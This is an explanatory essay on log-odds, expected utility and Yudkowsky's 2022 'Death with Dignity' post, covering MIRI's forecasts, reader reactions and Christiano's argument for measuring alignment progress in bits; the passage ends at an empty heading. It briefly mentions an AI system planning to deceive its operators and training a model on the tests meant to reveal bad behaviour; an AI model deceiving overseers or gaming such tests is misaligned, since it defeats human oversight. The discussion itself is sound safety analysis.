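# Choosing what to maximise when success is very unlikely: log-odds, expected value and the "Death with Dignity" argument

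## Probability, odds, log-odds and expected value

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its textbook cases mostly involve a reasonable chance of success, such as a bet on a coin or a walk that rain may spoil. It is harder to say what a person should try to maximise when success is very unlikely. One candidate is the probability of success. Another is expected value, which also takes into account how good success would be. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who thought it nearly certain that AI would wipe out humanity, suggested maximising the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Some people, faced with a chance that small, stop aiming at success and look for something they can still have, such as an honest or a decent end.

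Whether the first three aims ever give different advice depends on the arithmetic behind them. For one large class of decisions they never do.

### Odds and bits

The odds of success are the probability of success, p, divided by the probability of failure, or p/(1−p). A 50% chance gives odds of 1, usually written 1:1, and a 90% chance gives odds of 9, or 9:1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Because converting between the two loses no information, Yudkowsky's earlier essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* treats odds as just as legitimate a measure of uncertainty as probabilities.

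The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds of success. Even odds are 0 bits, odds of 2:1 are +1 bit, and odds of 1:4 are −2 bits.

| Probability of success | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | Probability after gaining one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 15% | 3:17 | −2.50 | 26.1% |
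| 1% | 1:99 | −6.63 | 1.98% |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −9.96 | 0.1998% |
| one in a million | 1:999,999 | −19.93 | just under two in a million |

When the chance of success is small, odds and probability are nearly equal, so adding one bit of log-odds nearly doubles the probability. At 50%, one more bit raises the probability only to two thirds. Near certainty, it roughly halves the chance of failure, for instance from 1% to 0.5%.

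People usually work in log-odds because it simplifies updating on evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. In an example from Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*, either Betty or Andrew is coming to collect someone from the airport, and both are equally likely at first. The observations that the car is blue, is already at the airport and honks have likelihood ratios for Betty of 1:2, 4:1 and 2:1. In bits, the log-odds for Betty are 0 − 1 + 2 + 1 = +2, so the odds are 4:1 and her probability is 80%. The terms can be added because, in the example, the observations are assumed to be independent given who is driving.

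So the distance between two probabilities in log-odds is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other, and it can be very different from the difference between the probabilities themselves. Yudkowsky's Read the Sequences essay compares the step from 0.502 to 0.503 with the step from 0.9999 to 0.99999. The first step is about eleven times larger in probability, but it takes only about 0.006 bits of evidence, compared with 3.3 bits for the second.

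On the log-odds scale, probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity, so adding a finite number of bits cannot make an impossible success possible. A project that people loosely describe as having "no chance" usually has finite log-odds, some way below −10 or −20 bits, so it makes sense to ask how many bits an effort would add.

Despite this convenience, log-odds are bad for combining outcomes. The chance that a die shows a number from 1 to 4 is the sum of four chances of 1/6, or 4/6. The odds for each face are 1:5, or 0.2, and four of those add up to 0.8, but the correct odds are 2. Adding the log-odds doesn't give the correct answer either.

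### The logistic success curve

Put log-odds on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical one, and the result is an S-shaped curve. With L for the log-odds in bits, its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L)).

This is a logistic function, which is why Yudkowsky calls it the "logistic success curve". It is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends, where success is very unlikely or almost certain. Between −3 and +3 bits, it rises from 11% to 89%. Gaining three bits therefore raises the chance of success from 11% to 50% when starting at −3 bits, but only from 0.1% to 0.8% when starting at −10.

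At probability p, the slope is ln 2 × p(1−p) per bit, where ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At 50%, it is about 17 percentage points per bit, roughly 250,000 times the slope at one in a million.

Yudkowsky jokes about the flat left end of the logistic curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. A computer security expert in the dialogue says that rushing to market could make a careless developer's chance of building a secure system ten times smaller, a drop "from 0.0% to 0.0%". This is a large loss on the log-odds scale, 3.3 bits, but no change in percentages rounded to one decimal place. Both descriptions are correct, and much of the disagreement over log-odds is about which one should guide effort.

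### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for this ticket and a pauper could not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses his example to separate money from utility, a number for how good an outcome is, or how strongly the person prefers it. Expected utility is the same weighted sum with utilities in place of ducats:

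EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome).

Ranking outcomes is not always enough to decide between options, as another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Someone going for a walk, with a 60% chance of rain, can take an umbrella or leave it. They would most like to stay dry without the umbrella, then to stay dry with it, and lastly to get wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so taking it is better. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is better. The choice depends on how far the middle utility is from the other two.

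In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney distinguishes two accounts of where the values in an expected-value calculation come from. On the first, the values are set independently of the agent's preferences among uncertain prospects, for example on ethical grounds, and the agent should maximise their expectation. The usual argument for doing so is that, over an endless series of independent gambles, it will almost certainly do better than any given rival rule. That argument is weak where there is only one attempt, as with the survival of a species. On the second account, utilities merely represent the agent's preferences among uncertain prospects, and the case for expected utility rests on conditions that those preferences should meet. This account is more useful here because it does not depend on repeated gambles.

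John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions in 1944. There are four of them, the coherence axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
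- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there are utilities for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as it is for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. A person likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. This method uses plain probabilities, without logarithms, to build the utility scale.

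The best-known defence of the transitivity axiom is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If he starts with A, he will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, leaving him with what he had at the start but less money. The completeness axiom is more doubtful, since it is far from obvious that everyone can rank, say, two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

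People's preferences about catastrophes can violate continuity. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small chance of death. A person who would accept no increase in the risk of extinction, whatever the benefit to those who survive, also violates continuity.

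The most famous counterexample to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In a draw of one ticket from a hundred, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest pay nothing to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and the rest pay nothing. In each choice, 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one picks, and without those tickets the two choices are identical. No set of utilities fits both preferences, yet it is hard to call the people who hold them irrational.

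Even so, expected utility remains the prevailing theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

### Two outcomes and one choice

Suppose a person chooses once among several options, and the only possible outcomes are success, with utility s, and failure, with a lower utility f. Each option has an overall probability of success, p, averaged over every uncertainty. If a plan has a 10% chance of success when a fair coin lands heads and a 30% chance when it lands tails, its overall probability of success is 20%.

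The expected utility of an option is then

EU = p × s + (1−p) × f = f + (s−f) × p.

Since s−f is positive, this is a straight line that rises with p. The odds p/(1−p) also rise with p, because the numerator grows while the denominator shrinks, and their base-2 logarithm rises with them. Probability, expected utility and log-odds therefore rank the options identically. This includes options with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are minus and plus infinity.

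The size of s doesn't affect the ranking, which is the same whether success is worth a thousand or a trillion times as much as failure. The umbrella problem can't arise either, because with only two outcomes there is no intermediate one to assign a value to, and any two scales that put success above failure differ only in their zero and their unit.

The result also does not require all four axioms. Tarsney defends a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance. Roughly, if two options carry equal chances of a payoff and differ only in how good that payoff is, an agent should choose the option with the better payoff. When there are only two outcomes, raising p moves some probability from failure to success, so this principle settles every comparison. Someone who rejects independence because of Allais can also accept the ranking, because Allais's example requires three different prizes.

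A small case shows how far the agreement goes. Let success be worth 1,000 and failure 0.

| Plan | Probability of success | Expected utility | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 1.0 | −9.96 |
| B | 0.15% | 1.5 | −9.38 |
| C | 0.20% | 2.0 | −8.96 |

C wins in every column. But the gaps don't match. From A to B and from B to C the expected utility rises by the same 0.5, while the log-odds rise by 0.59 of a bit and then by 0.42. For a single choice among the three plans the gaps are irrelevant, because only the order counts. They start to matter when somebody averages the numbers, adds them up or sets them against something else, and the proof also says nothing about a series of choices or a third outcome. That leaves five situations in which the objectives can part:

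- If an option is a gamble over several possible chances of success, the average of their log-odds is in general different from the log-odds of their average, and the two can rank options differently.
- Bits added across different projects can mislead, since a bit buys far more probability for a project at 50% than for one at one in a million.
- Anyone who trades bits against other goods, such as money, health or honesty, has to know how much a bit is worth, and that changes along the curve.
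- When choices come in sequence, the step that raises the log-odds most today may leave worse options for tomorrow.
- With more than two outcomes there is no single chance of success to convert, and, as the essay *log odds are better than probabilities* concedes, no neat rule connects the log-odds of three or more possibilities.

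## The 2022 proposal to measure efforts in log-odds of survival

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a discussion forum he founded. He had worked since the early 2000s on AI alignment, the problem of building a very capable AI that does what its makers intend. In the post he told others working on alignment that they were going to fail, and he suggested a different way to think about their work. The post drew more than 500 comments.

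### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky begins by predicting that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". MIRI had not solved it, and he thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, were hopelessly complicated. He expected Chris Olah's research on the internal workings of neural networks, at best, to let someone at an AI company warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He predicted that the managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and they would carry on because competitors were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

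Much of the pessimism comes from that last step. Yudkowsky thinks several things would all have to go right for everybody to survive, so success with only one of them, such as persuading one company to be careful, would leave the chance of survival close to zero.

This puts humanity on the flat left end of the logistic success curve. He says it is hard to stay motivated there, because doubling the chance of survival takes it only "from 0% to 0%". Both figures are rounded, as in his earlier joke about computer security.

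He proposes that people stop aiming to save humanity and instead aim to help it die with slightly more dignity than it would have had without them. He says it is more dignified if the managers of the fatal project hear a warning and find plausible reasons to ignore it than if nobody tried to work out how to give one. He defends MIRI's efforts in the same way, saying that without them people would have died wondering whether a serious attempt would have solved the problem.

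Yudkowsky measures dignity in units of humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit. The examples above make dignity sound like a matter of reputation or self-respect, and he does talk about how humanity will look on its tombstone. Under his definition, though, a warning that everyone ignores earns dignity only if the work behind it makes survival more likely, for instance because some other group of managers might have listened. When an imagined questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death without a fight, Yudkowsky answers: "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?"

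The accounting is looser for individuals. He says that someone who earns humanity one dignity point personally dies with a hundred. The hundred doesn't come from a formula and is meant to let people take pride in a contribution that probably won't save anyone.

Yudkowsky admits that enough bits would save humanity, but he tells readers not to set their hearts on it. He expects a handful of projects to add a few bits, followed by more bad news and then extinction. If small gains do turn out to matter, he thinks it will be because his picture of AI is wrong in some way that makes survival easier. He uses "miracle" to mean a favourable event that his model did not predict, and he argues that humanity will be able to use one only if it has already prepared. As an example of such preparation, in a conversation that MIRI published in November 2021, he wanted a group of trustworthy people who could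 run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results. He thought that any favourable surprise would plausibly require such a group, and none seemed to exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a favourable surprise, and that humanity would currently exploit it one time in ten. The chance of survival is then 0.1%. Preparation that doubles this to one time in five raises the chance of survival to 0.2%, a gain of almost exactly one bit, even though the preparation achieves nothing 99 times out of 100. Yudkowsky would probably call the 1% generous, since he says that when engineers misunderstand a rocket, it usually explodes sooner than they feared rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel.

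The weak point in this argument is the link between the preparation and the surprise. Nobody can foresee the surprise, so nobody knows which preparations will help. Clear thinking and the ability to run experiments are better candidates than a detailed plan for one kind of AI, because they help in many situations.

Yudkowsky also warns at length against making improbable assumptions to stay hopeful, and against lying or breaking other moral rules out of desperation. He adds that he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was closer to 50%.

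### A forecast, an objective and a state of mind

The post contains three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

The proposal combines three claims. The first is a forecast that humanity will almost certainly not survive, which is a claim about AI, companies and governments that events could prove wrong. The second is that people should judge a project by how many bits it adds to the log-odds of survival. This doesn't depend on the forecast. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 90% can also count bits, and one more bit raises that chance to 94.7%, which nearly halves the risk. The third is advice to stop tying one's feelings to success, take pride in partial progress, and keep looking at the facts. This advice depends on how people's minds work and also on the forecast, since someone who puts survival at 90% doesn't need consoling.

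The objective is the least radical of the three. In any single choice where the outcome is either success or failure, log-odds and probability rank the options the same way, so someone already trying to maximise the chance of survival would make the same choices. Yudkowsky seems to agree. When his questioner asks why it is wrong to pretend that a doomed scheme will work, he answers in terms of expected utility, then describes dignity as a heuristic that gives the same answer much faster. Using log-odds does change how progress feels. A year of good work that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the probability, but it adds one bit to the log-odds.

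Using odds rather than probability contributes little to this effect, since counting doublings of the probability would feel much the same. The two counts differ much only once survival is fairly likely, which Yudkowsky did not expect.

### How much of it was a joke

The post's date and ending both give reason to suspect that it was not serious. In the last exchange, the questioner notices that it is April Fool's Day and asks whether the post is a joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" and adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say if matters became that desperate. When the questioner asks which version to believe, he says to decide by working out what is true. One commenter took a long time to conclude whether these were Yudkowsky's real views or his guess at what he would think in a bleaker future. More than three years later, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests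 on Three Unsettled Questions*, still described the post as "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke".

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, cleared up most of the confusion in a comment. He said that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had read and endorsed it. According to Bensinger, the post was sincere except for the title and the closing exchange, which were jokes, and loose expressions such as "0%". He said the title was comical because neither a belief that doom is likely nor a way of framing one's work is a strategy. He denied that the post was a preview of something to say later, that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, and that it required its staff to think in terms of dignity.

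Bensinger's summary of the proposal described people trying to "incrementally improve our success probability" without becoming attached to the idea that the total would ever be high. It didn't mention log-odds. Yudkowsky approved the summary, so he probably didn't mean log-odds as an alternative to probability.

Bensinger added that MIRI's researchers did not all share the forecast. In a survey he had run a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He warned that such a small sample could differ greatly from the MIRI average. Three of the five gave humanity at least a 30% chance. At 30%, one extra bit raises the chance to about 46%, so these three had no reason to feel that they were working to get "from 0% to 0%".

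Yudkowsky had already used the phrase repeatedly in conversations with other researchers that MIRI published from November 2021 onwards, mostly to grade ways of failing. For example, it would be undignified to train an AI directly on the tests meant to reveal bad behaviour, less dignified to see bad behaviour in the tests and proceed anyway, and less dignified still to have no such tests. These grades had no unit, and the definition in bits came later. When asked in the same conversations how he would direct researchers if he were in charge, he said that he didn't know, and that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline" (the most likely course of events). He was therefore serious about the gloom and about being ready for a surprise months before the April 2022 joke.

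One person replied to Bensinger's comment that Yudkowsky seemed to expect nearly every approach to alignment to fail but gave other researchers no idea what to do about it, which left some of them feeling abandoned. Bensinger recommended thinking more clearly, resolving the field's main disagreements, trying new approaches to alignment, and building teams that could take advantage of a surprise.

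### How readers took it

Some readers said the post had moved them to act. One wrote that it had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, and that they should try to solve alignment themselves. They planned to spend four days on a formal account of human values, and expected the work to stay a hobby. Another decided they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. A third found hope less motivating than the thought that their friends and family would soon die, and wondered whether looking for a way to prevent this would be more worthwhile than a well-paid job.

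Others found it discouraging. One reader was dismayed at how many people had voted for the post, did not expect it to make them happier or more productive in reducing the risk, and asked them to explain their votes. Another granted that bleak news energises some people, but thought it would demoralise others, harm some of them psychologically, and make it harder to deal with people outside Yudkowsky's circle.

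The best-known objection came from a user, AI_WAIFU, who wrote that making dignity the goal is emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. AI_WAIFU would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future and, if the world did survive, would not want to look back on having settled for dignity. The objection is to the advice about one's state of mind, so someone who fully accepted Yudkowsky's forecast could still make it. Bensinger read it that way, and replied that Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people should try both attitudes and keep whichever works for them.

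Another commenter proposed keeping the idea but replacing the word "dignity" with "heroism", or simply "log-odds of survival", arguing that these would be just as accurate and more inspiring. This seems right about the definition, which doesn't mention death and would work equally well under a cheerful name.

One of the post's defenders imagined a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be so valuable. Evidence gradually mounts that it won't work, but the stakes feel too high to give up, so the inventor keeps making plans that make sense only if time travel is possible. If the inventor aimed for something smaller, such as a flying car, they could plan for the world as it is. The defender read Yudkowsky as asking people to direct their efforts at the situation they are really in.

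These comments come from people who chose to respond, often soon after reading, and they aren't evidence of whether anyone's work later improved or suffered. But they show that the same framing can affect people in opposite ways, which favours Bensinger's advice over any general recommendation.

### Changing the goal and leaving the beliefs alone

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short post by another LessWrong user, explains why someone might change a goal because it is hard to reach. Suppose someone cares a great deal about humanity surviving the century but believes that nothing they can do gives it a decent chance. They should still do whatever raises the chance most, but people in this position often lie in bed depressed or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures instead.

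The person could escape this trap in three ways. They could change their psychology so that a tiny chance moved them as much as a large one, which would be ideal, but experience suggests that it is very hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, which many people do and call hope. Or they could change their goal from survival itself to increasing the log-odds of survival through their own actions. Survival is all or nothing, and they expect to fail at it, whereas the log-odds can take any value and change whenever they do something useful.

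Changing either beliefs or goals is risky because it may change which action is best. The argument for changing the goal is that it does less damage, since it leaves beliefs about the world unchanged. A false belief leads to other false beliefs through inference. A researcher who decides that an alignment plan will work has to explain away the evidence against it, and may then misjudge what AI systems will do and how much time remains.

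For a single choice between success and failure, the new goal is harmless, but only if it is to raise the log-odds as much as possible. The wording above requires only an increase, so a person could satisfy it with one small useful act and then stop. It also makes the goal personal. Suppose a researcher's project would add one bit under their own leadership and two under a colleague's. Handing it over is better for humanity. The researcher will do so if they count the handover among their own actions, but may not if they want to have earned the bits personally.

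One commenter compared the change of goal to soldiers in a battle they expect to lose, who resolve to fight to their last breath rather than persuade themselves that a miracle will save them. The commenter recommended trying the attitude for an hour or two, reasoning that people who find it harmful will drop it. This may be too optimistic, since someone who has become despondent because of the attitude may struggle to notice the cause.

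### MIRI's turn to politics

In early 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had become even less hopeful about a technical solution, but the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they had expected. US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, for example, had opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

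Bourgon still thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but MIRI chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. This is the 2022 objective applied to a real decision, and it requires only comparing the plans' probabilities of success. Bourgon also repeated the advice neither to give up nor to pile up optimistic assumptions. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2021 remark about preparing for an unknown miracle, but ended the quotation just before the words about dying with dignity.

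Yudkowsky and Soares then made the case to the general public in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening", Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. In 2022 he had also argued for speaking plainly, because he thought any world that survived would do so partly by talking about the danger.

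Yudkowsky's 2022 post predicted that humanity would die, but his book with Soares makes a conditional forecast that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like present methods. Soares stressed the condition in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), pointing out that the first word of the book's title is "if". He asked people to read it like the warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but it is sensible to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds.

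Because the claim in the title is conditional, the overall odds of survival can be far better than the odds once a superintelligence is built. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 99%, and that there is a 2% chance of governments preventing it from being built. The chance of survival is then about 3%. If the chance of prevention rises to 20%, the chance of survival rises to about 21%, a gain of roughly three bits, without any progress in alignment. Someone can therefore be nearly certain of the claim in the title and still think politics worth the effort.

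MIRI's public tone has changed accordingly. In its late 2025 appeal to donors, it called the situation "not hopeless", and in the discussion that followed, an employee explained that MIRI tries many unusual things, each with a small chance of working. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yudkowsky responded, "Happy Coxon Day to all who will one day celebrate it" (Los Angeles Times, *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*, 2026). A week later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand copies of the book to celebrate "still being alive and fighting".

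Soares still expresses part of the older idea when he talks. In October 2026 he recalled a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis hoped that the atomic bomb, if it came, would find people playing tennis and not cowering. Soares said, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

### Present estimates of the odds

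Neither man publishes a regularly updated figure. In a September 2025 New York Times profile, also published as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, the reporter recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky had put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) called MIRI "kind of cagey" about its estimate and guessed 95% to 99%. On the podcast that Gioino reported on, Soares said he thought it more than 50% likely that humanity does not have another decade, but he did not consider the outcome inevitable. His answer covers only ten years and gives no upper limit, so it fits a wide range of views about the eventual outcome.

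In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. According to Bensinger, Soares's estimate of success later reached double figures, after a conference in Puerto Rico where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. Bensinger says it fell again when the political situation worsened and Soares lost confidence in some of the people he had met there.

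Most other people who work on AI safety are much less pessimistic. *Book Review* gives their typical estimates of a catastrophe as 5%, 15% or 30%. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. These figures do not all describe the same event, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone, but the definitions differ much less than the estimates do.

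| Estimate | Chance of avoiding disaster | Log-odds (bits) | Chance after gaining one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as the reporter recalled | 0.5% | −7.6 | 1.0% |
| MIRI, as *Book Review* guessed | 1% to 5% | −6.6 to −4.2 | 2% to 9.5% |
| Most others in AI safety | 70% to 95% | +1.2 to +4.2 | 82% to 97% |

Exame reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity. Taken literally, that would put the log-odds of survival at plus infinity, and no evidence could lower them.

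Yudkowsky's 99.5% and a risk of 10% differ by nearly 11 bits in log-odds. To move from one to the other by Bayes' rule, a person would need evidence about 1,800 times more probable on one view than on the other. A single incident or good argument rarely provides evidence that strong, which helps explain why the two camps have watched the same events for years without converging.

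## A lock with an unknown number of dials: log-odds as a unit of progress

The best argument for log-odds is that people whose forecasts are eleven bits apart can use them to agree on whether a particular piece of research was useful, even if they agree on little else.

One commenter on the 2022 post used a combination lock to make the argument. Someone trying to open the lock in the dark can't see how many dials it has, but learns that the first digit is 3. Each dial has ten digits. If there are three dials, the chance of guessing the whole combination in one try rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. If there are ten, it rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion. The gain in percentage points is ten million times larger for the three-dial lock, but in both cases the chance rises tenfold, a gain of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. An optimist who believes there are three dials and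 a pessimist who believes there are ten would therefore agree on how much progress was made, even though the optimist thinks 6.64 bits remain and the pessimist thinks about 29.9 do.

The lock example actually supports measuring progress by how many times the probability is multiplied, which is nearly the same as using log-odds only while the chance is small. With two digits missing, learning one raises the chance from 1% to 10%, a gain of 3.46 bits of log-odds. Learning the last digit also multiplies the chance by ten, but it makes success certain, so the gain in log-odds is infinite. The reason for using odds in particular is easier to see with an optimist who thinks success is likely.

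### Christiano's optimist and pessimist

Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked valuing actions by their effect on the log-odds. He gave an example in which he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then solve a problem that both men consider very important, such as how to make sense of what an AI system knows when its concepts are unlike human ones. The solution looks practical and suggests that the other big problems are easier than they seemed. Christiano's estimate of the risk might then fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

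| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before and after | 20%, then 10% | 99%, then 98% |
| Odds of survival before and after | 4:1, then 9:1 | 1:99, then 1:49 |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | about 1% |
| Doublings of the chance of survival | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Halvings of the risk | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Gain in log-odds (bits) | 1.17 | 1.01 |

A pessimist will dispute the claim that the work "halved the risk", and an optimist will dispute the claim that it "doubled our chances", but both can accept that it was worth about one bit. This is a better reason for using odds than anything in Yudkowsky's post. Christiano concluded that how much the work helps to solve the problem is a separate question from how doomed humanity is anyway. He thought bits mostly captured the first question, and he didn't think it was the real disagreement.

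The figures are invented, though, and the agreement depends on Yudkowsky's second figure. If the same success had moved him only from 99% to 98.9%, he would have gained 0.14 bits, about an eighth of what Christiano gained. The two men do seem to disagree about how much particular kinds of work help. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano calls Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability", the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He also thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to conclude that research on a technique won't help when the technique doesn't solve a problem at once. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties.

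Another commenter offered a version without logarithms. A plane has crashed in the ocean, and the survivors know the shore is to the west but not how far. The optimist thinks it is just over the horizon, and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away. Both should swim west, and they can agree on how far they have swum.

It's a good picture of what the unit can do, but it assumes that the swimmers know which way the shore is. Researchers who dispute whether interpretability is a step towards safe AI disagree about the direction, and a unit of distance can't settle that. People who agree about the distance covered can still disagree about what to do next. For example, a swimmer who is sure that the shore is a thousand miles away might do better to float and hope for a ship than to keep swimming.

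### When a step is worth the same number of bits

A third comment gave conditions under which the agreement is exact. Suppose that success requires research of at least some quality T. The quality that humanity will achieve is uncertain, with an average of m, and better research raises m. Suppose also that the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one but with fatter tails, whose width depends on a number s. The chance that quality exceeds the threshold is then

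p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m−T)/s)),

and taking the log-odds in bits gives

L = (m−T) / (s ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × (m−T)/s.

This is a straight line in m, so raising m by one unit adds 1.44/s bits whatever the value of T. If s = 1, one more unit adds 1.44 bits for an optimist and a pessimist alike. For an optimist who thinks average quality is two units short of the threshold, it raises the chance of success from 11.9% to 26.9%. For a pessimist who thinks it is ten units short, the chance rises from about 0.005% to 0.012%.

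The two people must still agree about the spread, s, because it doesn't drop out as the threshold does. If the optimist's distribution is four times as wide as the pessimist's, because the optimist is much less sure how things will turn out, a unit of quality is worth 0.36 bits to the optimist and 1.44 to the pessimist. Christiano and Yudkowsky do differ in how sure they are. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, because society has spent very little effort on it. Uncertainty about the threshold widens the distribution in the same way as uncertainty about the research, so in this model a confident pessimist should get more bits from the same progress than an unsure optimist.

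The logistic shape matters too, because if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a gain of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is worth more bits to someone who starts further away.

| Distance short of the threshold before the gain | Chance before and after, normal | Bits gained, normal | Bits gained, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003%, then 0.13% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
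| 3 | 0.13%, then 2.3% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.3%, then 15.9% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 15.9%, then 50% | 2.4 | 2.6 |

This is because a normal distribution thins out increasingly fast away from its centre, so a step back towards the centre multiplies the chance of success by more when it starts further out. With very fat tails, a step is worth less further out. On a Cauchy distribution, where extreme results are much more common, a gain of one unit (the distribution's own measure of width) is worth 0.43 bits to someone four units short, compared with 1.58 bits to someone one unit short. If a distant success would require extreme luck, improving the average does little to make it more likely.

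I would not treat the logistic case as more natural than the others. Log-odds stretch probabilities over the whole number line, but other functions do too. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Adam Howes, a statistician at Imperial College London, concludes that people use log-odds mostly for mathematical convenience. He cites the statistician Paul Allison's warning that this doesn't make log-odds "more likely to be a realistic representation of the real world" than the alternatives.

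Even so, the normal case weakens the result only moderately. The person four deviations short and the person one deviation short differ by a factor of about two in bits, compared with about 260 in percentage points. Even when the exact result fails, people with very different forecasts will usually agree much more closely in bits than in percentage points.

### Chances that multiply and chances that add

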